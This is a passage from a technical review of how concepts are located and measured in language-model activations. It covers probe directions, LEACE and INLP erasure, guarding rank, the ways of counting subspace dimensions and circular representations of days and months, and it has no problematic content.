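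**Partial least squares** (PLS) starts with the direction of greatest covariance with the label, which for a yes/no concept is again the difference of means. It then subtracts what the score along this direction predicts, finds the direction of greatest covariance in what remains, and repeats. It also works for numerical labels. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) used PLS on Llama 2 13B to predict the model's answers to questions such as when a person was born. For birth years, seven components explained 91% of the variance in the answers. Ordinary principal components did not yield a comparably small set of predictors, and PLS failed when the labels were shuffled.

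The number of PLS components can exceed the number of dimensions the concept needs. In the two-dimensional example, the best weights, (1, −0.8), are a single direction, but the first component is (1, 0), so a regression can reach those weights only after adding a second component. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) explains that the number of components needed depends on how the features are correlated, even when the label depends on only one direction. Heinzerling and Inui's finding that two to six components carry nearly all the information about each numeric property is therefore compatible with a single direction for each.

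### Weights or differences of means

A probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference of means, but the two are closely related for a yes/no concept. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the discriminant weights by the covariance of the activations gives a multiple of the difference of means.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference of means with the weights of a linear classifier as estimates of a concept's direction in image networks. They made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp printed over a photograph, so they knew how the concept changed each activation. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, although the classifier's weights separated the classes better.

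Their analysis assumes that a concept adds a fixed vector to the activation. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the reverse case, in which the label is computed from the activation's projection onto a subspace. In this case, the feature-label covariances span the wrong subspace unless one multiplies them by the inverse covariance of the activations, as in discriminant analysis. The better estimator therefore depends on whether the aim is to find what the model adds to an activation or what a later computation should use from it.

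Using only the means to read a concept can reduce performance. Henry found that discriminant analysis improved held-out AUC over the difference of means by 0.002 in 54 easy cases, but by 0.117 in 22 hard ones. The difference of means did worst on concepts such as deception and causation.

### Four tests of a candidate subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four tests. Each trains a linear probe on the part of the activations inside or outside the subspace:

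| Test | What it measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the concept, inside | As high as on the full activations |
| Leakage | Accuracy on the concept, outside | No better than always guessing the most common class |
| Purity | Error rate on another concept, inside | As high as from always guessing the most common class |
| Interference | Error rate on another concept, outside | As low as on the full activations |

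They applied these tests to BERT's activations for short biographies labelled with 2 genders and 28 professions. Each biography had one activation, from a special token that BERT adds to the start of a text. For the gender subspace, purity and interference concern profession, and the other way round. All figures are percentages:

| | Gender: retention / leakage | Gender: purity / interference | Profession: retention / leakage | Profession: purity / interference |
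|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 99.1 / 53.5 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 46.5 / 0.9 |
| Classifier weights | 99.3 / 98.7 | 70.0 / 25.5 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 13.5 / 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 26.6 / 0.8 |
| Components of class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 0.8 / 14.8 |
| Feature-label covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 70.0 / 26.5 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 0.8 / 15.2 |
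| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 70.0 / 26.5 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 26.6 / 15.1 |
| Random directions | 60.3 / 99.1 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 4.6 / 0.9 |

(Some results beat the "best possible" slightly, because probes with fewer inputs can generalise better.)

The subspaces found using classifier weights and LEACE both retained all the gender information that a linear probe could read from the full activations. But after the classifier-weight subspace was removed, a new probe still recovered gender with 98.7% accuracy. Removing the LEACE subspace reduced accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from guessing. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may not have a unique subspace. If so, findings about the shape of one subspace that retains a concept may not hold for another. This could affect many earlier studies of concept geometry, which checked only whether the subspace retained the concept.

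They attribute the high leakage to redundancy, meaning that BERT represents gender in more than one place. That may be right, but the two-dimensional example leaked too, even though its classes differed along a single direction. We should expect some leakage whenever we remove the direction of a probe's weights instead of the direction in which the class means differ.

The formula for LEACE also explains why its scores in the table match those of two other methods. Its retention and purity match those of discriminant analysis because both apply the same weights to the activations. Its leakage and interference match those of the feature-label covariance to within 0.1 points because both remove the same directions. LEACE and the covariance method find the same subspace and differ only in whether they project onto it obliquely or at right angles. For profession, this difference changes retention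 from 72.0% to 76.0% and purity from 0.8% to 26.6%. Anyone reporting a concept subspace should therefore specify the projection as well as the directions.

Purity also depends on the size of the subspace. A profession subspace made of random directions had a purity of only 4.6%, so a probe could read gender from it with 95.4% accuracy. A subspace made from the class means was even less pure, probably because some professions have many more women than others, so the differences between their means include gender. Erasing profession with LEACE raised the error rate on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, but erasing gender raised the error rate on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Erasing gender had less effect because its subspace has only one dimension, which leaves little room for overlap with other concepts.

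### Why the tests need three sets of data

Naowarat and colleagues used one set of biographies to estimate the subspace, another to train the probes and a third to score them. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data to estimate the subspace and train the probes. In that setup, LEACE automatically passes the leakage test because it makes the class means in the shared data exactly equal. The probe learns nothing from those data and guesses the most common class on the test data, even if the test data still contain the concept.

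The class means are slightly different in a new sample, so erasure leaves a small difference between them. A probe can use this difference if the activations hardly vary in that direction. The effect was modest for the original BERT, but after further training on the profession task, a probe could still predict gender with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 53.5% from guessing.

The problem was worse in HuBERT, a model of speech. After LEACE, a probe could still identify which of 39 speech sounds a moment of audio contained with 29.6% accuracy, compared with 7.8% from guessing. It could identify the speaker with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7%. The speaker test was especially hard because the 40 people used to estimate the subspace were not the 40 people in the other two sets. Estimating the subspace from the probe's own training data instead reduced leakage to the level of guessing. Estimating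 it from 1,172 speakers, but still with only 40 dimensions, left leakage at 39.7%. Using 500 dimensions cut leakage to 6.9%, but purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2%, so the larger subspace also held a lot of information about speech sounds.

LEACE does not guarantee an AUC of 0.5, even on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank two classes better than chance when their means are equal. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 75% of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but the AUC is 0.75. Means that are equal overall can also differ within a subgroup, such as nurses or surgeons.

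### Using the model's own predictions

A probe measures what a classifier can learn from the activations, which may not be what the model uses. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead measures information about a concept through the model's own next-word probabilities. Its main example is verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". It measures how much a part of the activation reduces uncertainty about the number of the next verb.

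Correlated features complicate this. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals the grammatical number, even after the direction that carries number is erased. Removing all information about number would require erasing the choice of verb too. Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining the concept part of one activation with the remaining part of another, chosen independently, and averaging the model's predictions over many such combinations.

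Their four criteria resemble those of Naowarat and colleagues, but the names can confuse, since "containment" here is close to purity. The table gives the results for subspaces found with LEACE, where 1 is ideal:

| Criterion | What it measures | Closest test above | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Share of concept information inside | Retention | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
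| Erasure | Share of concept information absent outside | Leakage | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Containment | Share of other information absent inside | Purity | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | Share of other information kept outside | Interference | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

For verbal number, Guerner and colleagues conclude that a one-dimensional subspace contains a large share of the concept information, and that erasing the subspace leaves other information relatively intact. The stability scores support the second conclusion well, but the share in the subspace is only about half. About a quarter of the concept information lies outside it, and the rest is unaccounted for, probably because the ratios compare information in the recombined activations with information in natural ones.

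Half was enough to control the models' grammar. When Guerner and colleagues replaced the concept part with one from a singular or plural context, both English models chose the matching verb form almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct form before the replacement. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in French, which the researchers attribute to the French model being smaller and trained on less data.

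### A distribution over directions

Probes trained on different samples have different weights. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, treat this variation as part of the concept and describe it with a Gaussian distribution over directions, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they generated 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. They then:

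1. drew 1,000 descriptions of each kind and trained a logistic regression probe on them;
2. repeated this 1,000 times, to get 1,000 weight vectors;
3. computed the mean and variance of each entry of the weights, ignoring correlations between entries;
4. sampled new vectors from the resulting Gaussian, within one standard deviation of the mean.

In three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the trained probes had cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, and the sampled vectors had similarities above 0.93. The higher figure is mostly due to the cut-off, which restricts each entry of a Gaussian vector to within one standard deviation of its mean. This reduces the variance to 29% of its original value, which alone would raise a cosine of 0.80 to 0.93.

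The sampled vectors usually classified descriptions at least as accurately as the trained probes. However, Zhao and colleagues tested each trained probe on descriptions outside its training sample, while they tested the sampled vectors on all 10,000 descriptions, which had been used to train the probes that the Gaussian was fitted to. Averaging many noisy probes would also improve accuracy, even if the concept had only one true direction. When Zhao and colleagues used the sampled vectors to make Llama 2 write more joyful film reviews, a single probe trained on all the data did about as well. The best average joyfulness score was 3.02 for the single probe and 2.98 for the sampled vectors.

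A Gaussian Concept Subspace is a distribution over probe directions, not a subspace in the sense used so far. Its variance is positive in essentially every entry, so its samples span the whole activation space. The width of the distribution mainly measures uncertainty about one direction, since probes trained on more data would be more similar. It is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions the concept occupies, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that more similar probes indicate a more compact concept subspace.

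## Counting the dimensions of a concept subspace

Once we have chosen a set of directions, it is easy to count the dimensions they span. It is harder to decide when to stop adding directions, and researchers use several rules that often disagree. The table applies five of them to the earlier two-dimensional example, in which two equally common classes have a within-class correlation of 0.8 and means that differ by (1, 0):

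| Count | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a constrained probe | Find the fewest dimensions from which a probe does about as well as from the full activations | 1 |
| Variance threshold | Count the principal components needed to reach a share of the variance, here 90% | 2 |
| Participation ratio | Measure how evenly the components share the variance | 1.3 |
| Rounds of INLP | Remove a probe's direction, train a new probe, and repeat until probes fail | 2 |
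| Guarding rank | Find the smallest edit after which no linear probe beats a constant guess | 1 |

The five results range from 1 to 2, although the class means differ along a single direction. None of them measures how many dimensions the model itself uses (the causal rank), because measuring that requires intervening on the model.

### The rank of a constrained probe

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace from which a probe could predict a concept. For each d, they trained a projection to d dimensions together with a probe that saw only the projected activation. Their count was the smallest d with accuracy within five percentage points of the best for that layer. They tried every d from 1 to 32 and then only 64, 128 and so on, so for a count of 256, the smallest sufficient d could be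 anywhere from 129 to 256. They ran the same search on randomly assigned labels as a control.

The count depends on the kind of probe that follows the projection. A linear probe for a yes/no concept reduces the activation to one number, w·h, so the count is 1 if the probe works. For a concept with C values, the count is at most C − 1. Hernandez and Andreas used an MLP, which can combine dimensions nonlinearly. On the exclusive-or example, an MLP would need two dimensions, while a linear probe would fail however many it had.

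The count also depends on the tolerance. If a concept's rarest values together make up less than 5% of the examples, a subspace can carry no information about them and still meet the accuracy target. The target is set relative to each layer's best score, so at a layer where the best probe for a balanced yes/no concept reaches only 55%, guessing is within the tolerance and the count would be zero. A small count can therefore mean that a layer represents the concept in few dimensions or that it hardly represents the concept.

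### Counts based on variance

Suppose the variances along three principal components are 4, 1 and 1. The first component accounts for 67% of the total and the first two for 83%. A threshold of 50% therefore gives one dimension, 80% gives two and 90% gives three.

The participation ratio does without a threshold. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

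The participation ratio here is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The ratio equals k when k components have equal variance and the others have none, and it approaches 1 when a single component dominates. A long tail of small components has little effect on the ratio but can greatly increase the number of components needed to reach a high variance threshold. With one component of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, the participation ratio is 4.0, but 81 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance.

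A third variant counts the components whose variance exceeds a fixed value. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) collected activations for 200 prompts and counted the singular values of their covariance matrix above 0.01. It found 57 to 63 in a Llama model of width 4,096, and 116 to 139 in a Qwen model of width 2,048. These counts depend on the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation quadruples the singular values. They also cannot exceed 199, because 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions around their mean. The paper calls its count the "effective rank", but other papers use that name for other formulas. The effective ranks of 1.7 to 1.9 reported for "is true" and "is false" are not whole numbers, so they cannot be counts of this kind.

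Applying any of these formulas to all the activations measures their total spread, most of which may be unrelated to the concept. Applying them to the class means fixes this, but a yes/no concept has only one difference between means, so the answer is always 1. Analysing the differences within many matched pairs, such as "he" and "she", can give a more informative answer.

Noise can make a concept with exactly one direction appear to need hundreds. Suppose every pair differs by the same vector of length 1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,000 dimensions. Along the concept direction, the difference is ten times the noise's standard deviation, so a probe could easily tell the members of a pair apart. But the noise has a total variance of 10, and the participation ratio of the differences (measured from zero, not from their mean) is 11²/(1.01² + 999 × 0.01²)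 = 108. Reaching 90% of the total variance, also measured from zero, would take 890 components. Computing the same count for pairs that do not differ in the concept shows how much of it noise alone can produce.

### Rounds of iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as a way to remove information such as gender from a model's representations. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

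1. Train a linear classifier and take its weights w.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, which removes the component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and continue until a classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common class.

For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension. With more than two values, a round can remove one dimension per value, so the number of rounds can be smaller than the number of dimensions removed and is not a reliable measure of the concept subspace's size. INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT in 20 rounds to erase 18 part-of-speech tags, and *LEACE* reports that a classifier could still beat the majority guess afterwards.

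The first experiments used GloVe, a set of word embeddings with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier perfectly separated words with male associations from those with female ones, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. They ran 300 rounds on biographies encoded by BERT, but the number of rounds is an input to their algorithm, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions gender spans there.

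Researchers still interpret INLP this way. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, applied it to personas such as a frustrated assistant or one that uses emoji. They compared activations for 350 maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt the persona, and removed directions until the classifier's accuracy was about to fall to chance. This took fewer directions in Llama 3 8B than in Qwen2.5 7B. Malik and ElSherief speculated that the same persona occupies a smaller subspace in Llama, and that this explains why Llama's behaviour changed more gradually when they suppressed the persona.

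### Why a yes/no concept has a guarding rank of one

INLP shows that removing a certain number of dimensions is enough, but fewer might have done. The guarding rank is the smallest number of dimensions that an edit must change to erase the concept. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for small edits directly, with a method called RLACE. It sets up a game between a classifier with weights θ, which tries to predict the concept, and a projection P, which removes k dimensions and tries to stop it:

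min over θ, max over P, of the average loss of the classifier θ·Ph.

Projections are awkward to search over because the average of two is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches over all such averages, alternating gradient steps on θ and P. In the paper's experiments, the final P was close to a true projection.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues applied both methods to BERT's activations for short biographies. They measured how well linear classifiers could then predict gender, which they wanted to remove, and profession, which they wanted to keep:

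| Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 1, by RLACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| 100, by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Removing one dimension was enough to erase a concept that INLP took about a hundred rounds to remove. Removing the other 99 lowered accuracy on predicting profession by seven points.

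The same is true of every yes/no concept. A linear probe trained with a convex loss cannot improve on a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal, as the LEACE proof showed. Let δ be the difference of means. If we replace every h with

h − (δ·h/‖δ‖²)δ,

then the difference between the new means is δ − (δ·δ/‖δ‖²)δ = 0. This edit changes one dimension, and a smaller one would change nothing, so the guarding rank is exactly 1 unless the means were equal to begin with. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call the edit mean projection.

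The guarding rank of a yes/no concept therefore cannot vary with separability. A concept that a probe detects with an AUC of 0.51 and one that it detects with an AUC of 1 both have a guarding rank of 1. So does a random labelling of the examples, because the two sample means will never be exactly equal. A plot of guarding rank against layer number would be flat for any yes/no concept, however much its separability changed across layers.

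For a concept with C values, the guarding rank is the number of dimensions that the centred class means span, which is at most C − 1. In principle this can be informative, since seven weekdays arranged in a regular heptagon have a guarding rank of 2. But sampling error moves each estimated mean slightly out of the plane, so the estimate from real data would almost always be 6. Detecting the heptagon requires estimating how much the means vary in each dimension and how much of that variation is noise, which again requires choosing between variance counts.

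The guarding rank also depends on the criterion for erasure. Even when the classes have equal means, a hyperplane can put most points on the correct side if outliers offset the rest, as in the earlier example with an AUC of 0.75. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved that for some sets of n points in d dimensions, some linear classifier makes at most on the order of n/d errors after any single projection. So removing one dimension is not always enough if erasure means that no linear classifier has high accuracy. They also propose projecting along the line between the classes' Tukey medians, which outliers affect much less than means, but Tukey medians take a lot of computation in high dimensions. Mean projection worked well on their real data.

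Guarding against nonlinear probes can require removing many more dimensions than guarding against linear ones. Suppose two classes are Gaussian with the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 1 in each of ten dimensions and the other a standard deviation of 2. The guarding rank against linear probes is 0 because the means are already equal. A nonlinear probe can use the difference in spread along any remaining direction, so guarding against it requires removing all ten dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore lets the experimenter choose how many dimensions its projection keeps. It first makes the means equal with a version of LEACE, then tries to match the classes' full distributions. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept, but also more of the other information.

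### The GPT-2 gender puzzle

A 2022 experiment on the 48-layer version of GPT-2 found a similar gap between the two methods in a generative language model. A linear classifier on activations from the middle of the network told sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After the experimenter removed the direction of the classifier's weights, a new classifier still reached 90%, and the model's output hardly changed. The experimenter had to remove more than five directions in this way to affect the model's use of gender. Yet removing a single direction found by RLACE reduced accuracy to about 50% and sometimes made the model write "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The same thing happened with left-wing and right-wing politics.

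The first result suggests that GPT-2 spreads gender over many dimensions, while the second suggests that one dimension holds nearly all of it. The classifier's direction and RLACE's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.6. The classifier's direction separated the classes cleanly, but the activations differed only slightly along it. Along RLACE's direction, the activations differed more, but the classes were less cleanly separated.

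Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain why a direction that classifies well can be a poor one to remove. INLP originally used support vector machines, which find the hyperplane with the widest gap between the classes, so the weights depend only on points at the edges of the classes. Interior points don't affect the weights, but they do affect the class means, and a new classifier can use any difference between the means that remains after the removal.

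Correlated noise, like reliance on edge points, can leave classes partly separable after a classifier's direction is removed. In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant weights use every point, but correlated noise tilts them away from the difference of means, so removing their direction still leaves an AUC of 0.63. If θ is the angle between the weights and the difference of means δ, removing the weights' direction leaves a difference of length ‖δ‖ sin θ.

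This formula gives a rough idea of what happened in GPT-2. A projection that removes one direction can equalise the means only if that direction is δ, so an ideal solution to RLACE's game is mean projection. If RLACE's direction was close to δ, a cosine of 0.6 means that removing the classifier's direction left 80% of the distance between the means (sin θ = 0.8). This would help explain why the next classifier did almost as well as the first.

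Ravfogel and colleagues, who developed INLP, began the work on RLACE as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but found that it was not for classification. The direction that best predicts a concept is generally different from the one whose removal best hides it. They proved this for linear regression, where the best predictor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy but the direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance of the activations with the label. When the objective is covariance itself, as in partial least squares, the two directions coincide and INLP is optimal. Overfitting does not explain why INLP needs many rounds, because it needs them even on the data used to train its classifiers.

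INLP's later rounds seem to act much like the removal of arbitrary dimensions, so it would be a mistake to count them as dimensions of gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used GloVe to test whether these rounds remove subtle traces of gender that mean projection misses. Mean projection reduced gender accuracy on two classes to 50.6% in one step, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Running INLP for 35 rounds also raised the correlation between word distances and human similarity judgments from 0.373 to 0.489, which could be a sign that more gender bias had gone. But most of that improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender accuracy was already close to chance. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average correlation of 0.478, with a 95% interval that included INLP's result.

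### How a change of coordinates changes the count

The number of INLP rounds can overestimate a concept's dimensions, and it also depends on more than the concept. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number can change while the concept and the information in the activations stay the same.

Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label L be the sign of S, either +1 or −1. N is irrelevant to the label. The activation is

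X = (S + aN, N),

where the number a determines how much of N is mixed into the first coordinate. Whatever a is, subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S, so a single direction is enough to predict the label perfectly. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves only N, so a one-dimensional edit is enough to erase the label.

Now apply INLP with a least-squares probe:

1. The covariance of X with the label is (c, 0), where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average size of S.
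2. The covariance matrix of X is [[1 + a², a], [a, 1]], and its inverse is [[1, −a], [−a, 1 + a²]]. The probe's weights are the inverse times (c, 0), which is c(1, −a).
3. INLP removes the direction (1, −a). What remains is the component along the perpendicular direction (a, 1), which is proportional to a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N.

If a = 0, the remainder is just N, and INLP stops after one round. For any other a, the remainder still contains some of S, so a second probe can beat guessing and INLP needs a second round. The share of the label's variance that the second probe explains is its squared covariance with the remainder, divided by the remainder's variance:

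R² = (2/π)a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²).

At a = 1, this is (2/π)/5, or about 0.13. We can also work out how often the sign of the remainder matches the label:

| a | R² after one round | Accuracy after one round | Rounds needed | Guarding rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 53% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 65% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 53% | 2 | 1 |

Changing *a* only changes the coordinates. An unpenalised linear probe makes the same predictions at every *a* because its weights can adjust to compensate. INLP's count can change because INLP removes each direction by orthogonal projection, and stretching or shearing a space does not preserve right angles. Rotation does preserve them, so it leaves the count unchanged. Mean projection takes one step at every *a* because the difference of means always points along the first coordinate.

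The proof also covers probes with a penalty on large weights. It assumes that INLP stops only when the next probe's weights are exactly zero, so it does not directly apply to the usual practice of stopping when accuracy is near chance. In practice, an experimenter would probably stop after one round at a = 0.1. In this example, a = 1 leaves the most behind. The count never exceeds 2 because there are only two dimensions.

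The overcount can be much larger in more dimensions. Jin and colleagues placed a concept that needs exactly two dimensions in a space of eight. Removing one direction at a time gave a count of two in rotated coordinates. When they stretched some directions three times as much as others, the count was eight for all 50 maps they tried, so the procedure had removed the entire space.

They also tested a practical stopping rule from a study that had interpreted tens of INLP directions in video models as evidence of a distributed representation. The concept was an angle, given by its sine and cosine, and the activations had four dimensions. With 4,000 examples, INLP stopped after one round in all 20 runs at a = 0. At a = 1, it took at least two rounds in every run and 5.75 on average, with a limit of eight. Each round removes two directions, so this average would imply 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional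 space. The count can exceed four because the study's procedure multiplies the projections together without keeping later ones orthogonal to earlier ones, so it can return to directions it has already removed.

Standardising each coordinate does not stop the dimension count from depending on the choice of coordinates. Jin and colleagues tried this with V-JEPA2, a video model, and a probe for whether a hand is touching an object. After ten rounds of removal, AUC was 0.60 in the original coordinates and 0.79 in coordinates that had been stretched and then restandardised. Someone using the second set would have concluded that the concept occupied more dimensions, even though the images and labels were the same.

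Whitening the activations first removes the dependence on coordinates. The weights of a least-squares probe are then parallel to the difference of means, so the first round erases a yes/no concept completely. But the count is then just the guarding rank, which is 1 for every yes/no concept. Any other information in the number of INLP rounds came from the choice of coordinates or from estimating directions with limited data.

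When a concept's direction is estimated from limited data, removing it can leave the concept detectable. Jin and colleagues drew examples from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian in which only the first coordinate determined the label. They estimated the difference of means from one sample, removed it, and trained a new probe on another. The new probe had an AUC of 0.88 when the estimate used 100 examples and 0.57 when it used 8,000. Removing the true direction gave 0.50. Extra rounds of INLP may therefore correct errors in the earlier ones, and collecting more data can by itself reduce the number of rounds.

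### What to report

The number of INLP rounds is still a valid description of an edit. If new probes fail on held-out data after 40 rounds, removing those 40 directions was enough to defeat those probes. An experimenter who wants to know whether the edit changes a model's behaviour should compare it with removing 40 random directions, which requires knowing the count. The count also shows how many perpendicular directions, one after another, gave above-chance predictions in the coordinates the model uses. This can be useful because a probe with an ordinary penalty on its weights also depends on those coordinates.

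The number of INLP rounds is weak evidence that one model or layer represents a concept more compactly than another. In Malik and ElSherief's comparison, Llama may have needed fewer rounds than Qwen because its persona directions are less correlated with other features, or because 350 problems gave better estimates of them. The effects they measured by editing activations do not depend on how the round counts are interpreted. The same caution applies to a plot of INLP rounds against layer number, because the correlations also differ between layers.

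Jin and colleagues recommend reporting every count with the geometry, the probe's loss and penalty, the covariance estimator, the sample and the stopping rule. They also recommend giving the number of rounds separately from the number of dimensions removed. Two further checks take little extra work. Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels shows how large a count the method produces when there is no concept to find. Repeating it on the real labels with half the examples shows whether the count still depends on the number of examples.

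For a yes/no concept, a guarding rank of 1 against linear probes can be predicted without an experiment, so it is not a finding. A curve of held-out AUC against the number of dimensions removed is more useful than the point where AUC crosses a threshold. The curve distinguishes a concept whose AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.55 in one round and then stays near there from one whose AUC declines steadily over 40 rounds. For a concept with many values, the corresponding curve shows accuracy against the number of dimensions kept, with the type of probe stated. Measuring accuracy separately for each value shows whether a small subspace has dropped the rare ones.

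## Sizes reported for concepts in language models

Published sizes range from one dimension to half the width of the model. The studies count dimensions in different ways, so a larger number does not necessarily mean that a concept takes up more of the model.

### Reasoning and factual recall

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 maths problems, which call for reasoning, with 200 factual questions, which call for recall. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and a width of 1,024. Nabi matched the two groups for length because length alone had separated them with an AUC of 0.994 in an earlier version of the dataset. On held-out prompts, the difference of means reached an AUC of 1.00 at layer 18, and a logistic regression probe on all 1,024 dimensions reached 1.00 at layer 12.

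Nabi concludes that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional, reasoning that the full probe could have combined several directions but did no better than the difference of means. But a linear probe for a yes/no concept uses a single direction, however many the model uses. Comparing the two can therefore show whether the difference of means is a good choice of direction, but not how many directions there are. Even that test is weak here, because both scores are at the maximum. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.991, so a direction for mathematical vocabulary might have done just as well.

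The count of one also doesn't identify which dimension it is. Nabi repeated the analysis on a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The best AUC was again 1.00, but the cosine between the two models' differences of means averaged only 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17.

For refusal, a model's tendency to decline some requests, studies disagree about whether one direction or several mediate it.

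### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues found their circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They grouped similar directions into clusters, 1,000 of them for GPT-2, and examined the part of the activation that each cluster reconstructed. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, three of the clusters contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order.

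Points spread over a plane do not have to form a two-dimensional feature. They could come from two one-dimensional features that happen to be plotted together, and Engels and colleagues test for two ways in which this can happen:

- **Independent features.** Latitude and longitude might each have a direction. If they vary independently, then for some rotation of the axes one coordinate carries no information about the other.
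- **Features that never occur together.** Each breed of dog might have its own direction. Many points then lie on a line, because the other feature is zero there.

The test for the independent case measures the mutual information between the two coordinates at many rotations and records the lowest value, in bits. This value is called the "separability index", but it is unrelated to linear separability. The test for the other case finds the narrow band around a line that contains the largest share of the points. A feature that does not split should have high mutual information at every rotation and a small share of the points in any narrow band.

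The days of the week scored 0.95 bits on the information measure and 47.5% on the band measure. On a circle, one coordinate narrows the other down to two values however the axes are rotated, so the information never falls to zero. Seven noiseless points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 1.95 bits. The band score is harder to explain, because a line can pass through only two of the seven corners, which would hold 29% of the points if the days were equally common. Unequal frequencies, or weak activations near the centre of the circle, could explain the excess.

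Because the scores are a matter of degree, Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. But they found few other interpretable features of this kind, so a good score alone is weak evidence that a cluster is interpretable.

The test supports the claim that the plane does not split into two separate directions, but it does not establish that two dimensions are enough. The circles for days and months appear in the second and third principal components of their clusters. The first component reflects how strongly the feature is active and sets the radius, so the whole arrangement is closer to a cone, which takes three dimensions. In later experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers fitted a probe with two outputs, the coordinates of a point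 on a circle. That probe would give a size of two for any number of values, including seven days or twelve months.

### Continuous quantities on curves

Engels and colleagues also gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday". At layer 30, this phrase fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, as it would if the model represented time continuously. The names of the days alone had formed seven clusters with nothing between them. A curve is a natural arrangement for continuous quantities.

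A curve has one degree of freedom, because a single number gives the position along it, but it can bend through many dimensions. Bending also changes which probe works. Suppose that a quantity measured in degrees places the activation at that angle on a circle of radius 1. A probe that separates 10° from 20° has weights along the line between those two points, which is the direction of 105°. The score of any other point is then the cosine of its angle from 105°:

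| Values to compare | Scores from the 10°/20° probe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10° and 20° | −0.09 and +0.09 | Correct order |
| 100° and 110° | +1.00 and +1.00 | No difference |
| 190° and 200° | +0.09 and −0.09 | Reversed order |

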